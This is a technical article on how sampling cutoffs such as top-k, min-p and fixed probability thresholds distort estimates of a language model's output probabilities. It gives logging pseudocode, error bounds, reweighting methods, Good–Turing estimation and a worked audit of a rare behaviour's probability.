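With 10,000 draws per prompt, the observed counts would usually match the table. Top-k, min-p and the fixed cutoff all leave 30 names, so the names prompt alone can't distinguish them. The numbers prompt identifies top-k, because its count stops at 30 again, and the pets prompt separates min-p from the fixed cutoff.

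The outsider needs to know the model's untruncated probabilities, for example from published weights, to estimate the value of a setting. Under top-p, the untruncated probabilities of the tokens that appear add up to p or just above it on every prompt. Under a fixed cutoff, every token with probability above ε eventually appears, and none below it does. A single prompt may still leave a wide range of possible values. In the names example, any cutoff between 0.0008 and 0.02 gives the same 30 names. Prompts whose probabilities decline gradually narrow the range more.

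The number of draws needed to detect a cutoff depends on how much probability lies below it. If a single token has a probability just under 0.0003, it takes about 10,000 draws without that token to conclude with 95% confidence that the sampler masks it. Testing for all the tokens below the cutoff together takes far fewer draws, provided the interface reports the untruncated log-probability of each token it draws. If tokens below 0.0003 hold 4% of the probability at each step, as they did on average in human-written text, a 1,000-token sample should contain about 40 of them, and finding none would be strong evidence of a cutoff. If a post-trained model gives such tokens only 0.1%, a 1,000-token sample has a 37% chance of containing none even without truncation, and reaching 95% confidence takes about 3,000 tokens.

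Without reference probabilities, outputs can suggest that a cutoff exists but can't show how much probability it removes. In the example, masking 40% of the model's probability leaves 30 names that each appear one time in 30. A model that gave each of those names a probability of one in 30 would produce the same distribution of samples with nothing masked.

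## How to check, correct and report the error

A researcher who runs a model directly can measure how much a cutoff changes an estimate, because the sampler already computes the necessary numbers. The first step is to state the target distribution. If the target is the output of a deployed product, sampling with the product's settings is enough. The procedure below is for estimating the model's own distribution at temperature one.

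The best correction is usually to turn truncation off and sample again. Reweighting and bounds are useful when the truncated samples are impractical to replace, or when someone else drew them and published the logs.

### Logging the kept mass

This function draws one output, with or without a cutoff, and records what the later steps need.

```
function draw_output(prompt, cutoff, truncate, max_tokens):
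    text  = prompt
    log_W = 0     # sum of the logs of the kept masses
    m     = 1     # smallest probability of a drawn token,
                  # ignoring steps that drew the top token
    repeat up to max_tokens times:
        p    = softmax(logits(text))   # temperature one, no other filter
        kept = all tokens with p >= cutoff
        if kept is empty: kept = the most likely token
        Z    = sum of p over kept
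        if truncate:
            v = draw from kept with probabilities p / Z
            log_W = log_W + log(Z)
        else:
            v = draw from all tokens with probabilities p
            if v is not the most likely token: m = min(m, p[v])
        text = text + v
        if v is the end token: stop
    return text, log_W, m

from N truncated outputs:
    L         = 1 - average of exp(log_W)
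    low(B)    = (sum of exp(log_W) over outputs that show B) / N
    high(B)   = low(B) + L

from N untruncated outputs, for any cutoff e:
    L(e)      = share of outputs with m < e
```

The function adds logarithms because the product of the kept masses can become too small for a computer to store. For example, 10,000 kept masses of 0.9 multiply to about 10⁻⁴⁵⁸. The function ignores steps that drew the most likely token because the fallback always keeps that token, however improbable it is.

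The probabilities must come from the full softmax, because if another filter has already removed some tokens and rescaled the rest, the logged kept masses will be too high and L too low. Logging during generation is also safer than recomputing the values later, because logits can change with the batch size, the number of texts the model processes at once. Khanbayov and Kurban found that changing the batch size moved next-token logits by up to 0.94. A shift that large in one logit changes the token's odds by a factor of about 2.6, which can easily move it across a cutoff.

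### Two estimates of the lost mass

L can be estimated from truncated outputs as one minus their average weight, or from untruncated outputs as the share that contain a masked token. Khanbayov and Kurban prove a formula for estimating the distance between two truncation rules from samples of only one of them, and both estimates are special cases of it in which one of the rules truncates nothing.

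Each estimate is an average of numbers between zero and one, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds its error. With N independent outputs for one prompt, the error is below √(ln 40 / (2N)) with 95% confidence. This bound is 0.030 for 2,000 outputs, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 18,400. It doesn't depend on the length of the outputs or the size of the vocabulary.

For the same number of outputs, the average weight is at least as precise as the count. A weight lies between zero and one and has mean 1 − L, so its variance is at most L(1 − L), which is the variance of one output's contribution to the count. But the untruncated run has a larger advantage, because a single run estimates L for every cutoff. Suppose five outputs have smallest token probabilities of 0.02, 0.004, 0.0007, 0.0005 and 0.0001. A cutoff of 0.0003 would make one of them unreachable, a cutoff of 0.0009 three, and a cutoff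 of 0.005 four.

The same run can cover other masking rules if the software also logs each drawn token's rank (for top-k), its probability relative to the top token's (for min-p), and the total probability of the tokens ranked above it (for top-p).

Experiments in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* suggest how large L can be at ordinary cutoffs. They used 500-token texts from Qwen3-0.6B, a small post-trained model. In the median text, the least likely token had a probability of about 0.0008, so a cutoff of 0.0009 would have made roughly half of the texts unreachable. The sampler had already applied top-k at 20, so the share is probably higher for untruncated texts.

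Comparing the two estimates also helps catch mistakes. With 2,000 outputs of each kind, they should agree to within about 0.03. A larger gap suggests that one of the runs used a filter or setting that the researcher doesn't know about.

### Reweighting the truncated samples

Counting each truncated output as W instead of one gives the lower bound derived earlier, and adding L gives the upper one.

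Uneven weights make a weighted average less precise, because a few outputs with large weights can dominate it. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ W)² / Σ W²

As *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) explains, the effective sample size ranges from 1, when one output has all the weight, to N, when all the weights are equal. For truncation weights, it is at least the sum of the weights, because W² is at most W. If 2,000 outputs have an average weight of 0.62, the effective sample size is at least 1,240.

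The weights usually become more uneven as outputs get longer. Suppose the kept mass at each step is 0.9 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, independently of the other steps. The effective sample size of 2,000 outputs is then about 1,825 at 100 tokens, 800 at 1,000 tokens and 20 at 5,000 tokens.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions an accurate estimate takes about exp(D) samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the target distribution. If each token adds a similar amount to D, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with length. *Importance Sampling* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion, and adds that the number grows only linearly with the chi-squared divergence.

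If the target is the model's own distribution, D is infinite whenever the cutoff masks anything the model could produce, so no number of samples is enough. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* states the general requirement that the sampler and the target must have the same support. The weights can recover only the whole-output distribution.

A high effective sample size does not rule out this problem. If every output has 500 tokens and every step has a kept mass of 0.99, all the weights are equal, so 2,000 outputs have an effective sample size of 2,000 even though the lost mass is 99.3%. The effective sample size also describes the whole collection, so a value of 1,240 is weak evidence of a reliable estimate if only ten outputs show the behaviour.

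Researchers who want example outputs to read, as well as an average, can draw from the existing outputs with replacement, in proportion to their weights. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) describes this standard method. These draws approximately follow the whole-output distribution, so they still leave out everything the cutoff masked.

For behaviours that are too rare to appear in ordinary samples, importance sampling works if the researcher replaces the truncated sampler with one that can produce every output. ARC uses the identity

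P_p(B) = E_g[1_B · p(x) / g(x)]

where g is a distribution chosen to make the behaviour B more common. For a language model's replies, g could be the same model, untruncated, with an added instruction that encourages the behaviour. Teacher forcing under the original prompt gives p, and the run with the added instruction gives g. Since g gives every output some probability, the average is unbiased, though it can be very noisy if g is a poor choice.

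### Checking whether the cutoff forbids a particular output

A researcher who suspects that a cutoff is hiding a behaviour can write or find an example of it and score the text by teacher forcing. The highest cutoff that still allows the text is the lowest probability among the tokens that aren't the model's top choice. If that probability is 0.0007 for a harmful reply, the model can still produce the reply with a cutoff of 0.0003, but not with one of 0.0009.

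Multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the probability of the whole text. Adding up these text probabilities over several distinct examples of a behaviour gives a lower bound on the model's probability of that behaviour, even if no sample has ever shown it. The bound is usually tiny because the examples leave out so many other ways to write such a reply.

One forbidden example doesn't show that the behaviour is unreachable, because a different wording, or a different division of the same text into tokens, may avoid the improbable token. It helps to check where the low probabilities fall. If ten differently worded examples are all blocked at the first token, the cutoff probably blocks the main way of producing the behaviour. If each is blocked at a different unusual word, some other wording can probably still produce it.

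Scoring can introduce errors because inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang don't compute probabilities in exactly the same way when they score a complete text in one call as when they generate text. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* reports that, with top-k set to 20, SGLang's scoring interface gave zero probability to 37% of the texts that SGLang had just sampled. For vLLM, the figure was 0.6%.

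Replaying each text through the normal generation process fixed the error. At every step, the software recorded the model's probabilities and then forced the next token to be the one in the text. Neither engine then gave zero probability to any text it had generated, and the recorded log-probabilities matched the originals to within about 0.00004. Someone who can't replay texts this way should leave undecided whether a token with a probability close to the cutoff was masked.

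### Lowering the cutoff towards zero

Another check is to repeat the measurement at several cutoffs, for example 0.001, 0.0003, 0.0001 and zero, and see whether the result changes. As the cutoff falls to zero, so does L, and the truncated frequency must approach the model's own probability, though not necessarily smoothly.

In the earlier pets example, the model names a reptile with probability 0.095. The truncated frequency is zero at a cutoff of 0.1. It is 0.079 at a cutoff of 0.05, 0.075 at 0.035, 0.073 at 0.03 and 0.096 at 0.02. Someone who lowered the cutoff and stopped at 0.03 would see three similar values and might think the estimate had settled. The problem is worse for the teachers' names, where the combined frequency of the 500 less common names is zero at every cutoff from 0.02 down to just above 0.0008, and then jumps to 0.40.

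A flat stretch in the curve is therefore not enough reason to stop lowering the cutoff. L is a better guide, because the truncated frequency is always within L of the true probability. If L is 0.002 at a cutoff of 0.00001, lowering the cutoff further can change the result by at most 0.2 percentage points.

One set of untruncated samples is enough for the whole sweep. An untruncated sampler can produce every output a truncated one can, so reweighting works in this direction. The researcher logs each output's kept mass W at every cutoff of interest. To estimate the results for a given cutoff, they weight each output reachable under that cutoff by 1/W and give the rest zero weight. The weights become uneven in long outputs, so the effective sample size matters here too.

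Sometimes the estimate is still changing at the end of a sweep. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* gives the total variation distance between vLLM and SGLang, running the same model for 500 tokens, as 0.86 with top-k at 5, 0.59 at 20 and 0.45 at 100. Because the values had not levelled off, the researchers reported each one with its k and declined to estimate the distance without truncation.

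### Zero hits and unseen outputs

If none of n truncated samples shows a behaviour, the 95% upper limit on the model's probability of it is about 3/n + L. When L is an estimate, the limit must also include the error in L. One simple way to keep 95% confidence overall is to allow each term a 2.5% chance of error, which replaces 3/n with 3.7/n and adds the Hoeffding margin to L. With 10,000 truncated samples, none showing the behaviour, and an estimated L of 0.05, the limit is about 0.0004 + 0.05 + 0.014, or 0.064.

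When L is very small, the Hoeffding margin is too wide, and it is better to draw untruncated outputs and count those that contain a masked token. If none of 2,000 outputs contain one, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.0015 on L itself.

Good–Turing estimation answers a broader question, which is how much probability belongs to outcomes that haven't appeared yet. The estimate is the share of samples whose outcome appears exactly once. If 1,000 samples contain 180 answers that nobody saw twice, the next sample has roughly an 18% chance of being something new. *Forking* (2026) gives the exact relationship:

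E[K₁(n + 1)] / (n + 1) = Σ p(v) · (1 − p(v))ⁿ

where K₁(n + 1) is the number of outcomes that appear exactly once in n + 1 draws, and the right-hand side is the expected unseen probability after n draws. With a single draw the estimate is always 100%, whatever the distribution, so it needs a reasonable number of samples to mean anything.

Its guaranteed accuracy is modest. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a theorem by McAllester and Ortiz that the error is at most

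1/N + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − γ. For 2,000 samples and 95% confidence, this is 0.11.

Like the rule of three, a Good–Turing estimate describes whichever distribution produced the samples. For the 530 teachers' names, 1,000 untruncated draws give an estimate of about 0.18, which is close to the true unseen probability. With a cutoff of 0.001, the sampler can produce only 30 names. Each appears about 33 times, so the estimate is zero. Adding L corrects this estimate too. Here it gives exactly 0.40, the model's probability of producing a name outside those 30.

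Good–Turing works best on short outcomes such as names, final answers or first tokens. Almost every long text is unique, so the estimate for whole texts will be close to 100% and won't be very useful. LeBrun and colleagues point out that the chance of seeing a new sentence in natural language probably stays above zero even for samples many orders of magnitude larger than all available training data.

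### What different kinds of access allow

*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* works out how many queries it takes to estimate the distance between any two language models. Each query supplies the text so far and returns some information about the next token. The table shows the number of queries needed to estimate the distance to within δ for outputs of n tokens, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. K is the largest number of tokens that either model can choose from at any step.

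| What a query returns | Enough queries | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|
| The exact probability of every token | n/δ² | n/δ² |
| Probabilities with relative noise σ | (n + n²σ²)/δ² | (n + nσ²)/δ² |
| One sampled token | n²K/δ² | nK/δ² |

With exact probabilities, the method is to sample outputs y from one model, π, score them under the other, μ, and average the positive part of 1 − μ(y)/π(y). The first row shows that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. If only sampled tokens are available, the best known method and the proven minimum still differ by a factor of n.

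Logs are valuable because an outsider who sees only text has to estimate each token's probability by sampling repeatedly from the same position. A token with a probability of 0.0008 takes more than 1,000 draws to appear reliably. In the paper's synthetic test, an estimator with only samples needed about 600 times as many queries as one with exact probabilities to reach the same accuracy.

Many interfaces offer something in between. If the user can turn truncation off and the interface returns the probability of each drawn token, those probabilities are enough to estimate L by counting.

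The harder case is a truncated run that lists only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, with their probabilities from before truncation. If the least likely token on the list is below the cutoff, the list contains the whole kept set and Z is exact. Otherwise, other kept tokens may be missing from the list, and Z lies somewhere between the listed total, S, and 1. Using S at those steps gives a weight that is never too high, W₋, and the bounds become

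average of 1_B · W₋ ≤ P_p(B) ≤ 1 − average of 1_not-B · W₋

The upper bound comes from applying the lower bound to outputs that don't show the behaviour. In the teachers' names example, the 20 listed names have a total probability of 0.40 and the true kept mass is 0.60, so the bounds are wider than necessary but still correct.

Leaving a step out of the product because its cutoff falls beyond the logged tokens would be a mistake, since this treats the step's kept mass as 1. Khanbayov and Kurban logged the 2,048 most likely tokens and excluded steps where a rule's cutoff fell beyond them, and they warn that this can understate the distance. With a fixed probability cutoff ε, logging enough tokens avoids the problem, because at most 1/ε tokens can have a probability of ε or more. A list of 2,048 is always long enough for a cutoff of 0.0005, but a cutoff of 0.0003 could require 3,333.

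### A worked audit

Suppose a researcher samples 2,000 outputs for one prompt with a cutoff of 0.0009, and ten of them show a behaviour the researcher is worried about. The raw frequency is 0.5%. The average logged weight is 0.62 for all 2,000 outputs and 0.40 for the ten that show the behaviour.

The lost mass is 1 − 0.62, or 0.38. The reachable part of the behaviour has an estimated probability of 10 × 0.40 / 2,000, or 0.002. The unreachable part could have any probability from 0 to 0.38, so the model's probability of the behaviour lies between about 0.002 and 0.382. The raw figure of 0.005 is inside this range, but the truncated samples give no reason to prefer it to 0.05 or 0.3.

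The researcher then draws 2,000 outputs without a cutoff. If the first estimate of L was right, about 760 of them should contain a masked token. A count of 900 would be a reason to check the settings for an error. If no output both shows the behaviour and contains a masked token, the unreachable part of the behaviour has a probability of at most 0.0015 by the rule of three. The upper end of the range then falls from 0.382 to about 0.0035.

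This still treats the reachable part as exactly 0.002, but that figure is an estimate from only ten hits. If the hits' weights are all close to 0.40, allowing for sampling error in both parts gives a range of about 0.001 to 0.0055, with 95% confidence.

Nearly all the information in this estimate comes from the untruncated samples. If the behaviour's true probability is 0.002, the researcher would expect about four hits in the new 2,000 outputs, and four hits alone give a 95% interval of roughly 0.0005 to 0.0051. Eight hits in 4,000 outputs, all drawn without a cutoff, would have given an interval of about 0.0009 to 0.0039, which is narrower than the combined one. The truncated outputs are worth reweighting because they already exist, but any new outputs would be more informative if drawn without a cutoff.

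If a reply's opening tokens determine whether it shows the behaviour, a researcher who can't draw untruncated samples might still narrow the first range by using the weights and L for those tokens alone.

### What to report

Khanbayov and Kurban recommend publishing the kept mass at every step, which lets other people recompute the distances. A complete report would include:

- the target distribution: the model, a named product or human language
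- the model version, the software and its version, the batch size and the length limit
- the temperature and every truncation setting, including those switched off, and the order in which the software applies them
- the number of prompts, and of samples and hits for each prompt
- L with its margin of error, and whether it came from weights or from counting
- the raw frequency of each behaviour, with its lower and upper bounds under the model's own distribution
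- for a behaviour that never appeared, the zero-hit limit with L added
- the result at two or more lower cutoffs, including zero if possible
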